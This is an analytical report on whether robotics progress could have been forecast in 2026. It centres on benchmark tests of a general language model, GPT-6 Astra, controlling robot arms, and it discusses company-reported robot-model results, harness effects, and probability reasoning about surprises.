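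S1's results are more useful to a forecaster than GEN-1.5's because Skild tested the method with different amounts of data. It trained pairs of models with the same architecture, data and computing power, prompting one with video and the other with words. According to DataNorth, after 100,000 hours of data the video-prompted model succeeded at 66% of unseen tasks and the word-prompted model at 9%. With only 1,000 hours, the word-prompted model did better. A developer who had compared the two methods only on a small dataset would have chosen the one that did worse with more data. Testing chain-of-thought prompting only on small language models would have been misleading in the same way.

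### Company results and outside checks

Generalist and Skild have a commercial interest in these results. Generalist offers its models to early customers, and Skild has raised nearly $1.7 billion, according to The Robot Report. The success rates above for GEN-0, GEN-1, GEN-1.5 and S1 come from the companies' own tests. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* points out that Generalist's announcement of the model included no independent validation. Xiaomi also tested its own model, and some of the ScaleVLA researchers work at Galbot, a robot company.

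An independent test of GEN-1.5 would need the same safeguards as a test of π0.7, including a search of the pretraining data for close matches to the test tasks. Generalist says it did not plan the data around those tasks, but a dataset covering homes, warehouses and factories probably includes many jars and zips.

Companies sometimes test each other's models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes trials in which Xiaomi trained its own model and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on an average of less than 10 hours of data per task. Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time. Both models were tested on the same robot and tasks, which makes them easier to compare, but Xiaomi had a strong incentive to tune its own model more carefully.

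The best-supported claim is that more data, especially more varied data, improves success on real robots. Lin and colleagues, Generalist and Xiaomi each found this with their own models and tasks. They did not repeat one another's experiments, and none of their results confirms another's fitted curve. Outsiders can check the academic study most easily, because Lin and colleagues released their code, data and models. Xiaomi has promised to release its code and trained models too, which would let other laboratories repeat its tests.

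## GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller: what it could and could not do

Generalist and Xiaomi gave their models extensive robot training, but Astra came first on RoboDojo without any training specifically for robot control. In later tests, it was good at working out what a task required, and often at simple grasping and placing. It was much less reliable when a task needed a precise fit, a quick reaction or well-coordinated hands. It was also slow and expensive.

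### How Astra moved the simulated arms

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra control of two simulated arms. Each attempt began with a text describing the arms, the table and the task, and then the same steps repeated:

1. The software sent Astra images from three cameras, one with a general view and one on each wrist, along with the current positions of the grippers and joints.
2. Astra chose a target for one or both grippers and wrote a short note explaining the choice. For each gripper, it could set three coordinates, three angles and how far the gripper opened.
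3. Conventional software planned a path and moved the arm. If the arm couldn't reach the target, it stayed still and Astra received an error message.
4. After a movement, Astra received new images and a measurement of how far the gripper had ended up from the target.

An attempt failed if Astra gave up, used all 100 calls, or ran out of simulation steps, which long movements used up faster. The researchers provided no ready-made commands such as "pick up", because these would have done part of the task for Astra. They also gave it no depth measurements, so it had to judge distances from ordinary colour images.

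Other language models did very badly with the same set-up. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88% over 2,100 attempts. DeepSeek-Flash, which had only 420 attempts, scored 1.92%. All three models used the same path-planning software, so the software can't explain Astra's lead.

### Where the lead came from

RoboDojo's overall score is the equally weighted average of five category scores. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, which has the best overall score of any robot model, and with those of the best robot model in each category.

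| Category | Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot model in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |

Astra led DM0.5 by 3.14 percentage points overall, but the open-ended category added almost 6 points to that lead. Averaged over the other four categories, DM0.5 was ahead, 23.7% to 20.4%. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could easily have ranked a robot model first.

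The differences on individual tasks were even larger.

| Task | Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Completing an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Matching an opponent's mahjong tile (make_kong) | 0% | 90% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
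| Playing tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |

Astra often failed at tasks it seemed to understand. In the mahjong task, for example, the researchers saw it select the correct tile, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. In one attempt at building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

But Astra did well at some tasks that need more handling than reasoning, such as pushing a block into place, which requires sustained contact but very little thought about the goal. Counting partial credit, it also scored 76.4 out of 100 for folding clothes, while the best of the four leading robot models scored 57.5. Astra may have done well because small mistakes in these tasks are easy to correct. If a push goes slightly wrong, Astra can look at the result and push again, but recovering from a fallen tower is much harder.

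Astra and the robot models were not compared on equal terms. Astra received a description of each task from the benchmark's wiki, including how the simulator awarded partial credit. The robot models' scores came from the public leaderboard, and nobody reran those models with the extra text. But at least one of them, π0.5, had received further training on RoboDojo's tasks. Zhang and colleagues also could not rule out that OpenAI had trained Astra on material related to the benchmark.

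The lead did not last long. The researchers used the leaderboard as it stood on 10 September, and by 1 October Williams (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra had been top only "briefly".

### Learning from mistakes and from examples

Astra could sometimes correct for a faulty camera or arm without any explanation of the fault. Zhang and colleagues took eight versions of a task in which Astra had to pick up a named object, all of which it could normally do, and interfered with the images or the controls.

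| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| Only one wrist camera working | 3 |
| Every movement off by about 10 cm in a random direction | 3 |
| Coordinates reversed | 4 |

In one attempt with reversed coordinates, Astra wrote at its fifth call that it had forward and backward the wrong way round. It changed direction and eventually picked up the scissors. The tool's description listed the reversed limits, which may have helped it notice the error. Eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the faults by difficulty. The researchers did not test whether a robot model would have done as well.

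Astra needs this kind of feedback because its first estimate of a position is often rough. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked it to estimate how far away objects were from images and details of the camera. In three examples, its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres, which is accurate enough to move towards a bowl but not to put a tube in a hole.

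It is less clear whether Astra benefits from demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues showed it one successful example of each task, recorded with the objects in different positions, and compared 340 matched attempts. Its success rate was 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with an example made up of images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with a written one. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene, or that an example is little help to a model that already understands the task but can't carry it out.

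Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on five tasks from another benchmark, with 50 attempts per condition. Success rose from 64% without an example to 78% with written steps, and to 86% when they added video frames and a record of the movements. Giving Astra only the first and last frames reduced success to 46%. The improvement from written steps alone could be due to chance, but the rise to 86% probably isn't. The two teams used different tasks, software and descriptions, so it is hard to say when an example will help Astra.

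### Results on other simulated benchmarks

Researchers soon tested Astra on several other benchmarks. The last column of the table below gives the highest score by a robot model in each comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | Tasks that depend on memory | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Tabletop tasks with altered scenes or instructions | 83.5% | 85.5% |
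| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Tasks that depend on touch | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboLab-120 | Everyday tasks described in words | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | A humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92%) on RoboMME. The best robot model on the leaderboard had learned from RoboMME demonstrations, and its developers report 75.5% for a version trained on nine times as much data. Astra matched or beat a human reference score on 13 of the 16 tasks, though the person chose from ready-made skills while Astra directed the gripper itself.

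Astra's strong result on RoboMME suggests that its weaker memory score on RoboDojo was partly due to the set-up. Zhang and colleagues' software kept only the two latest sets of images, so Astra could remember earlier scenes only through the accompanying text. A forecaster who judged Astra's memory by its RoboDojo score would have underestimated it.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate on RoboLab-120 was 57.1% with a standard budget for each attempt and 69.2% with ten times that budget. The best robot model on the leaderboard on 15 October was FLUX 3 Action, with 42.9%. The comparison does not control for the cost of running each model, so it doesn't show which would do better for the same money.

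The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. Galbot tested Astra on only ten RoboLab tasks, most of which involved picking up the right object with one arm and putting it in the right place. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and π0.5 in 18 of 50.

The other four results in the table come from Zhou and colleagues, who ran 10 or 20 attempts per task, fewer than the official tests require. They also tested Astra on RoboDojo and obtained 26.9%, somewhat higher than the original result. They describe Astra's performance as zero-shot, meaning it had no robot-specific training, but on these benchmarks they gave it demonstrations in its input. By the stricter definition, which also excludes examples in the input, only the original RoboDojo result was zero-shot. On UniVTAC, Astra also received touch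 readings and exact depth measurements.

### Hands, wheels and legs

Most of the benchmarks where Astra did well use simple two-finger grippers. Multi-fingered hands are much harder to control, because the policy has to place each finger and keep several points of contact steady at once. On RoboCasa GR1, Astra's hand sometimes opened a drawer and then pushed it shut. In another task, it repeatedly repositioned its fingers but could not grip an eggplant firmly.

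Galbot found the same weakness on ten tasks with simulated robot hands with fingers. Astra scored 16.6 out of 100, counting partial credit, while a version of π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations of each task scored 44.2. In some attempts, Astra closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away.

Combining the two models worked better than using either alone. π0.5 proposed a short series of movements, and Astra either kept them or replaced them with its own. The combination scored 61.6 with fingered hands, although Astra changed only about 12% of the movements. On ten RoboDojo tasks with grippers, the combination succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 for Astra alone. Astra could redirect π0.5 to the right object or help it recover after dropping something.

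Combining Astra with π0.5 did not help with every task. Astra alone was better at sorting objects and slightly better on the ten RoboLab tasks, which π0.5 had not been trained on and for which it often proposed poor movements.

Galbot also tested Astra on robots that move around:

- **Navigation.** Astra followed written directions successfully in 92% of 50 simulated trials and found a named object in 82% of another 50. These were the best results in Galbot's comparison, though Astra took long detours when searching.
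- **Mobile manipulation.** With help from a robot model, Astra completed 38.7% of its attempts at household tasks that required moving both the base and the arm.
- **Walking.** Astra made five attempts to guide a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course by specifying the motion of its body in detail. It never reached the goal, though it became more stable and got further.
- **Humanoid tasks.** Astra beat the published results of reinforcement learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks, but separate pretrained controllers handled the movement of the whole body.

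Astra was therefore much better at telling a robot where to go than at making it walk there. This is broadly the pattern Moravec described in 1988, although Astra's success with simple grippers shows that a model can be good at some kinds of movement and bad at others.

### Understanding a task and carrying it out

Zhou and colleagues labelled 164 tasks from their five benchmarks by what each one required, often giving a task several labels. The table shows Astra's success rate on tasks with each label, across all five benchmarks and on two of them separately.

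| Requirement | All five | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding instructions, rules or goals | 73% | 92% | 31% |
| Generalization | 59% | 76% | 19% |
| Memory | 57% | no tasks | 57% |
| Precision | 36% | 78% | 16% |
| Complex movements, such as rotating or pouring | 35% | 59% | 9% |
| Long sequences of steps | 33% | 63% | 17% |

The combined figures exaggerate Astra's weakness in precision. Nearly half of the precision attempts, but none of the attempts labelled as understanding, came from RoboCasa GR1, where Astra did badly in general. On RoboTwin, it succeeded at precision tasks about as often as on the benchmark overall.

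Astra's weakness in complex movements is more consistent. Four of the benchmarks included both tasks that required such movements and tasks that depended on understanding, and Astra did much worse at the movement tasks on all four. In one pouring task, it tilted the container correctly but did not keep the opening above the cup. Zhou and colleagues then built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with simple goals and difficult movements that combine turning and shifting an object. Astra succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

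On long tasks, Astra's plans often did not account for how one step would affect the next. When Zhou and colleagues asked it to put a bowl in a drawer, it opened the drawer first, and the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl. The plan made sense in words but did not allow for the space the open drawer would take up.

Some of Astra's trouble with contact comes from missing information. On five touch tasks, with 100 attempts per condition, it succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 50% when it also received the forces on the gripper as text. In one attempt to place a bottle on a shelf, the force rose sharply, and Astra backed away, corrected the bottle's position and tried again. Images from the touch sensors raised success to only 30%, perhaps because they were harder for Astra to interpret than numbers. Astra still failed half of its attempts with the force readings, so it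 must have had other problems too.

A study of a much smaller model gives better evidence that understanding and movement are partly separate skills. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, on a two-armed version of RoboLab-120. The model's plans named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct, and it completed 8.3% of the tasks.

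The researchers, from the company Luma AI, then trained Qwen on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as stacking and picking things up. They used reinforcement learning and Qwen's own successful attempts, with no examples from a larger model. The share of correct movement commands rose to 85%, and its success rate rose to 74.0%, about the same as Astra's 72.2%. Qwen's choice of objects and destinations hardly changed, so it had evidently understood most of the tasks already and needed to learn how to move.

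Pikus and colleagues saw the reverse in MolmoAct2, a robot model they tested on a real robot. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three trials but failed all three times when they asked it to put the cube behind the bowl.

### Trials on real robots

Astra's results on real robots range from almost complete failure to almost complete success. Zhang and colleagues kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks, all run before they stopped testing for safety reasons. Astra completed only one trial, in which it stacked bowls. It failed every attempt to insert a charger, insert tubes or stand bottles upright. The 3% success rate is not a fair estimate because the sample is too selective.

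In separate tests on a two-armed humanoid, Astra moved rigid and soft objects but could not put toast in a slot. When it tried to fold a shirt, it brought the corners together but then could not make the result neat.

Zhou and colleagues report that Astra succeeded in 40% of their real-world trials without demonstrations. It was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed completely at some tasks that required a particular angle or path. It also chose unsafe grasps and tried movements the arm could not make. With repeated corrections, a single task could take about 20 minutes.

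The best result comes from Pikus and colleagues, who recreated ten RoboLab tasks with a real pair of robot arms and ran each three times. Astra succeeded in 29 of the 30 trials with Luma's harness, but in only 11 of 30 with one made by another group, Robocurve. Luma's harness used depth cameras and a program that outlines objects to tell Astra where each one was in three dimensions, so Astra had less need to judge distances by eye than it did on RoboDojo. Many of Zhang and colleagues' real tasks also required a tighter fit. These differences could explain much of the gap between 3% and 97%, but nobody has run the same real tasks with both set-ups.

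Williams describes a more eye-catching demonstration by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. Simonian gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Its fifth attempt was very good. We can't infer much about how often Astra succeeds from a single demonstration chosen by an employee, but the result is consistent with the idea that Astra does best when it has time to inspect its work and try again.

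### Delay and cost

Luma's real-world tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, each took Astra 6.6 minutes and cost $4.87 on average. Astra made about 19 decisions per task, and each decision took 19 seconds. At that rate, it would finish nine tasks in an hour of continuous work, at a cost of about $44.

Astra was also slow in simulated tests. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as a family of specialised robot models, though they caution that the test conditions were not directly comparable. The cost varied more. On RoboMME, Astra made an average of 9.5 calls per attempt, which cost only $0.39. On RoboDojo, Galbot used 1.13 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or about 23 million each. Letting π0.5 propose the movements cut this to about 12 million, which is still a lot for one attempt at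 a tabletop task.

The delay also limits which tasks Astra can do, because a moving object won't stay in place for 19 seconds the way a bowl on a table will. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes in its surroundings. Williams adds that the model is far too large to run on a robot's own computer, so a robot would probably still need a smaller local model in case its internet connection failed.

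Astra can avoid the delay by writing a program before the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues asked it to play a simulated piano with a pair of fingered hands, each with many joints. It wrote code that sent new joint positions every 0.05 seconds, then listened to the result and revised the code. After 33 attempts at "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.902 on a measure that counts both wrong and missing notes, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.886. So Astra can produce fast, coordinated movements when it can plan them in advance and practise.

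The programs did worse on harder or unfamiliar music. Astra reached only 0.599 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne after 150 attempts. When the researchers moved "Twinkle" up two semitones and ran the same program again, its score fell from 0.902 to 0.683. Practice in a simulator is also cheap and safe, whereas 150 attempts at an unfamiliar job could do a lot of damage in a real kitchen.

Smaller models may be more practical. Luma's trained version of Qwen matched Astra's 29 successes out of 30 on the real arms, and each task took 2.4 minutes and cost $0.29. It still needed about six seconds for each decision, which is too slow for catching a cup, though adequate for putting one away.

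## Whether the Astra result could have been foreseen

Anthropic's July 2026 robot tests made the direction of progress fairly predictable, but not the timing or the size of the jump. Nobody seems to have forecast that a general model would beat the specialised robot models in September.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI told Fortune in November that its robotics researchers had started the year betting on Sora because a video generator has to capture how the physical world works. The company says it then found that it could apply its general models, including Astra, to robots directly.

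This account came after the event, but a statement from March supports it. When OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app, a spokesperson said Sora's researchers would continue "to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics", as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman has also said that the robotics team grew out of the same research programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots but aims for everyone having a personal*.

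OpenAI had tied its robotics work to video models before it released Astra. This doesn't show how likely it thought the alternative was, since a company can fund one approach while thinking another has a fair chance of working. In March, OpenAI also had a reason to stress that the Sora research would continue, because it was closing a product that had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT.

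OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists about 40 test results in nine areas, none of which is robotics. If the company had known that Astra could outscore specialised robot models, it would probably have advertised it. Thijs Simonian, the OpenAI employee who had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge, posted his demonstration the week after the launch.

The reorganisation is harder to interpret. OpenAI moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware and applied teams into its product organisation. According to Infobae, Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a sign that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem. But Ryan notes in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Altman had been urging staff to abandon "side quests" while the company prepared for a possible stock market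 listing in early 2027. OpenAI left its booked stand empty at a robotics conference that same week, so the decision probably came late. Either a sudden change of mind about the technology or a sudden need to save money would explain that.

By November, OpenAI also had evidence besides RoboDojo. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* cites a simulated test by Nvidia in which an agent built on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialised model. Even if results like these persuaded OpenAI to reorganise, they are little evidence of what its researchers believed before September.

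### Anthropic's robot tests

The best evidence available beforehand comes from Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published on 9 July. They tested twelve models from five developers on bodies that ranged from a simple pendulum to a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. Depending on the test, a model could control the body in one of four ways:

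- choosing each force or movement itself
- writing a program to control the robot
- training a controller with reinforcement learning
- directing a pretrained robot policy, or correcting the movements it proposed

The overall score, a normalised average across nearly all the tests, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The models still rarely succeeded without help. Mythos Preview did best, completing 5.5% of 200 attempts at kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, when it controlled a simulated arm directly. Many of the models completed none.

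Opus 4.6 seldom finished the task, but it was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. A forecaster who followed Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's advice to look for smoother measures would have seen steady improvement in these partial steps while the success rate was still close to zero.

Two other findings look important in hindsight. On the simple control tasks, newer models were rarely better than older ones at the first attempt but improved much more after seeing what had gone wrong. Astra later relied on the same kind of correction on RoboDojo. When written descriptions replaced the camera images, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. This suggests that newer models had started to get spatial detail from the images that the descriptions left out.

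Berman and colleagues wrote before Astra's release that they expected further gains. That timing makes their statement better evidence than any of the later claims of surprise, but they gave no number or date.

### Extending the trend

Opus 4 and Mythos Preview came out less than a year apart. If the best overall score had kept rising as fast as it did between those two models, it would have reached about 0.5 by September. Nobody can convert that score into a success rate on RoboDojo, because it mixes several robot bodies and methods of control.

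The arm tests allow a closer comparison. Success under direct control had risen from about zero to 5.5%, so another five months at that pace would have brought it to roughly 8%. Astra then scored 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the benchmark that Anthropic had adapted. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra demonstrations and used different software, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a projection from the trend would still have been far too low.

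A forecaster could have done better by paying attention to the tools. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor, a red X that a model could move over the gripper's camera image to learn which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A forecaster who started from 32% and allowed for a better model would have expected language models to be useful for simple arm tasks fairly soon.

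Someone extrapolating from the trend would also have expected the result from the wrong company. The trend was clearest among Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly in many of the tests, although it was among the best at training controllers. Anyone who had run GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo in the summer and seen it score under 1% would have had little reason to expect 22% from OpenAI's next flagship.

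Language models also improved at working alongside a robot policy faster than the July results suggested. On the standard kitchen tasks, the robot model MolmoAct did worse with any of the language models supervising it than it did alone. Mythos Preview lowered performance more than some weaker models did because it overruled MolmoAct too often. A few months later, Galbot found that Astra and π0.5 together beat either one alone on some groups of tasks. Galbot used different tasks and a different robot model, which may explain part of the change.

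Predicting that a language model would come first also required knowing how weak its rivals were and which tasks the benchmark included. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* argues that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at might have put another model first.

### The case for surprise and the case against

Roboticists had good reasons to think a language model could not control a robot's movements without training on robot data. In 2022, a Google system called SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to carry out each one. Williams explains that researchers came to see producing the movements as the bigger bottleneck. RT-2 could produce them the following year, but only after training on robot demonstrations. From then on, most of the field assumed that movement required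 robot data and argued about how to get enough of it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra did without that data. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that its abilities had "kind of shocked people" but that it was not very useful yet.

The Astra result was arguably foreseeable, partly because the setup made the task easier. Conventional software planned the arm's movements, and the simulated objects mostly stayed put while Astra processed each step. Under those conditions, moving a bowl requires recognising it, estimating its position and correcting the error after each look. Language models had been improving at all three, and a few could already sometimes put a plate on a stove. On this view, simple picking and placing was bound to become reliable eventually, and Astra's failures with tubes and towers are to be expected from a model without robot training.

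That argument is fairly convincing for picking and placing, but it was easier to make after September than before. It also doesn't explain Astra's lead at pushing a block and folding clothes, or why the improvement came in one release and not over several years. In terms of the three kinds of surprise that Ganguli and colleagues described, the ability to control robots was not very surprising, but its timing was.

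### Where the skill may have come from

OpenAI has not explained how Astra came to control robots. Its launch post does report large gains over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three areas that might have helped.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating items on a computer screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
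| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% |

Whether it is using a computer or controlling a gripper, a model looks at an image, picks a location, acts and checks the result. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) draws this comparison and calls systems that control robots this way "robot-use agents". But a screen is flat, so practice at clicking would not teach a model to judge depth.

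An AI model that designs a car transmission has to reason about shapes and positions in space. Williams writes that Astra's demonstrations of 3D modelling led people to ask whether it might be good at robotics, so some observers saw the connection before they knew the answer. But they could only have seen it after the launch, which came only days before the first robot demonstrations.

Astra's later behaviour supports the idea that geometry matters. When Wang and colleagues let it write code during robot tasks, 123 of the 132 programs it ran did geometry. In a typical case, it took the position of a tube in the camera image, calculated the line from the camera through that point, and found where the line met the table. But Astra could not run code in the original RoboDojo test, so it must have made its estimates without programs like these.

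The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that Astra had become far better at working out how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions. This fits how it recovered from reversed coordinates on RoboDojo. But OpenAI ran Astra on the puzzles with two settings changed, which may explain part of the rise in its score.

OpenAI could also have trained Astra on robot recordings or simulations. It had a robotics team and a research programme on simulating the world, so it presumably had suitable data. Wang and colleagues write that frontier models can control robots "without any robot-specific training", but they work outside OpenAI and cannot know what the model was trained on. The launch post describes the training only in general terms. Ordinary web text also contains robotics papers, simulator manuals and control programs, which a model could learn from without its developer intending it.

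Results from rival models are some evidence that Astra's skill did not depend on something only OpenAI had. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.1, which was already out when Astra launched, scored 29.1. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon scored 48.2 and 46.2. If two other developers could match Astra within three months, the skill probably comes mainly from general progress shared across developers, though those two may also have added robot data after seeing what Astra could do.

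OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing whether Astra's training included robot or simulation data. To find the cause, it would have to train versions of the model without the computer-use or design tasks and test them on robots, which would be very expensive at Astra's size.

### How much depends on the harness

The software around Astra affects its robot scores so much that early tests may have understated what language models could do. Wang and colleagues measured this by keeping the model the same and changing the harness one part at a time. They used 111 RoboDojo attempts that covered all 42 tasks, with four attempts at each of the 23 tasks whose results varied most. They kept five changes:

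1. Astra could see every earlier image from the attempt, not just the last two sets.
2. Each movement stopped after about 0.8 seconds so that Astra could look again. The path planner occasionally produced a wild swing, and the official harness let it finish.
3. Astra received the gripper's actual opening and the forces on its fingers. Before this, it saw only the opening it had asked for, so it could not easily tell whether it was holding anything.
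4. A separate model estimated depth from the ordinary camera images.
5. Astra could run code to calculate positions, and the limit of 100 decisions no longer applied.

The table shows the effect of adding each change to the ones before it. The score includes partial credit.

| Harness | Score out of 100 | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 29.7 | 22.5% | not reported |
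| + all earlier images | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| + short movements | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| + gripper readings | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| + estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| + code, no decision limit | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

The depth estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they usually showed correctly which objects were nearer, and that was apparently enough to reduce failed grasps. In 42 of the attempts, Astra closed its gripper on nothing 41 times without the estimates and 16 times with them.

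Several more elaborate ideas did not help. Astra scored lower when it gave movements relative to its current position or used named skills such as "pick". Demonstrations made no clear difference, and earlier tests had mixed results. Letting Astra send up to four movements at a time raised the score from 38.0 to 42.0, mostly because fewer attempts reached the decision limit.

The new harness nearly doubled the success rate, adding about 21 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra under the official harness had added about 22. However, Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and used the same 111 attempts to decide which changes to keep, so the final score is probably a little too high. The last step also combined two changes, and all the tests were in simulation.

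Robocurve, whose harness did much worse than Luma's in the trials by Pikus and colleagues, later found a similar effect on real robot arms. It asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, first with Robocurve's original controls and then with new tools that let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports ten attempts with each.

| | Original controls | New controls |
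|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference to success, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Both versions were allowed the same number of calls to the model, which may favour the new controls because they can send several commands in one call. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the speed setting from that of sending several commands.

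In July, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic warned that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with a good controller, and their cursor had already shown how much one tool could add. The 5.5% success rate mostly reflected a poor connection between Mythos Preview and the arm, so a forecaster who read it as the limit of what the model could do was mistaken.

The harness can't explain the whole jump, because GPT-5.5 did much worse than Astra with the same software. But a weak harness may have hidden progress in the earlier models. Wang and colleagues tested only Astra with the improved version, so it is not known how GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview would do with it. If the older models completed 10% or 15% of their attempts with it, anyone who had built a good harness in the spring could have foreseen the Astra result. If they still failed almost every time, success rates would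 have given little warning even with careful testing.

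## Forecasting robots when some surprises are to be expected

Nobody seems to have predicted that Astra would top a robot leaderboard, but we can still predict that robots will produce more surprises. A surprise is something that people thought unlikely, and so many unlikely things could happen that some of them probably will.

### Adding up small chances

Suppose ten breakthroughs are possible this year, such as a robot hand that can thread a needle or a robot that learns a recipe from one video. Each has a 10% chance, regardless of whether the others happen. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one is about 65%. A forecaster could correctly call each breakthrough unlikely and still expect at least one surprise by the end of the year.

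Real breakthroughs are not independent. Many robot models start from similar vision-language models, so one better general model could bring several breakthroughs at once. Suppose the year is equally likely to be a good one, in which each breakthrough has an 18% chance, or a bad one, in which each has a 2% chance. Each breakthrough still has a 10% chance overall, but the probabilities of different total numbers of breakthroughs change.

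| How the ten breakthroughs are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 7% |
| Good year or bad year | 52% | 13% |
| All ten happen or none do | 10% | 10% |

When breakthroughs share a cause, years with no surprise become more common, and so do years with several. Competition makes both less common. If ten companies compete for a contract that is certain to be awarded to one of them, each may have only a 10% chance, but there will be exactly one winner.

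Robot breakthroughs probably tend to arrive together. Within weeks of Astra's release, researchers found that it beat specialised models on separate benchmarks for memory, touch and two-armed tasks.

### Calibration and bias

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. They will often be wrong about single events, but they can't expect to be wrong on average in a direction they already know, because if they know that their forecasts tend to be too low, they can raise them.

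The same applies to changes of mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a useful household robot will be on sale by 2030, and thinks next year's news will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. For 30% to be right today, the good news must have a one in four chance:

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

Her forecast will most likely fall a little, but it might jump, and on average it stays where it is.

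Forecast dates can therefore slip without anyone being biased. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance every year, the median date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later for every year without a breakthrough. Something like this may have happened on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In October 2024, the median forecast on its question *When will there be a robot available for sale* was June 2040 for a robot that could safely change a baby's diaper without help. A year later, forecasters there expected it in July 2041.

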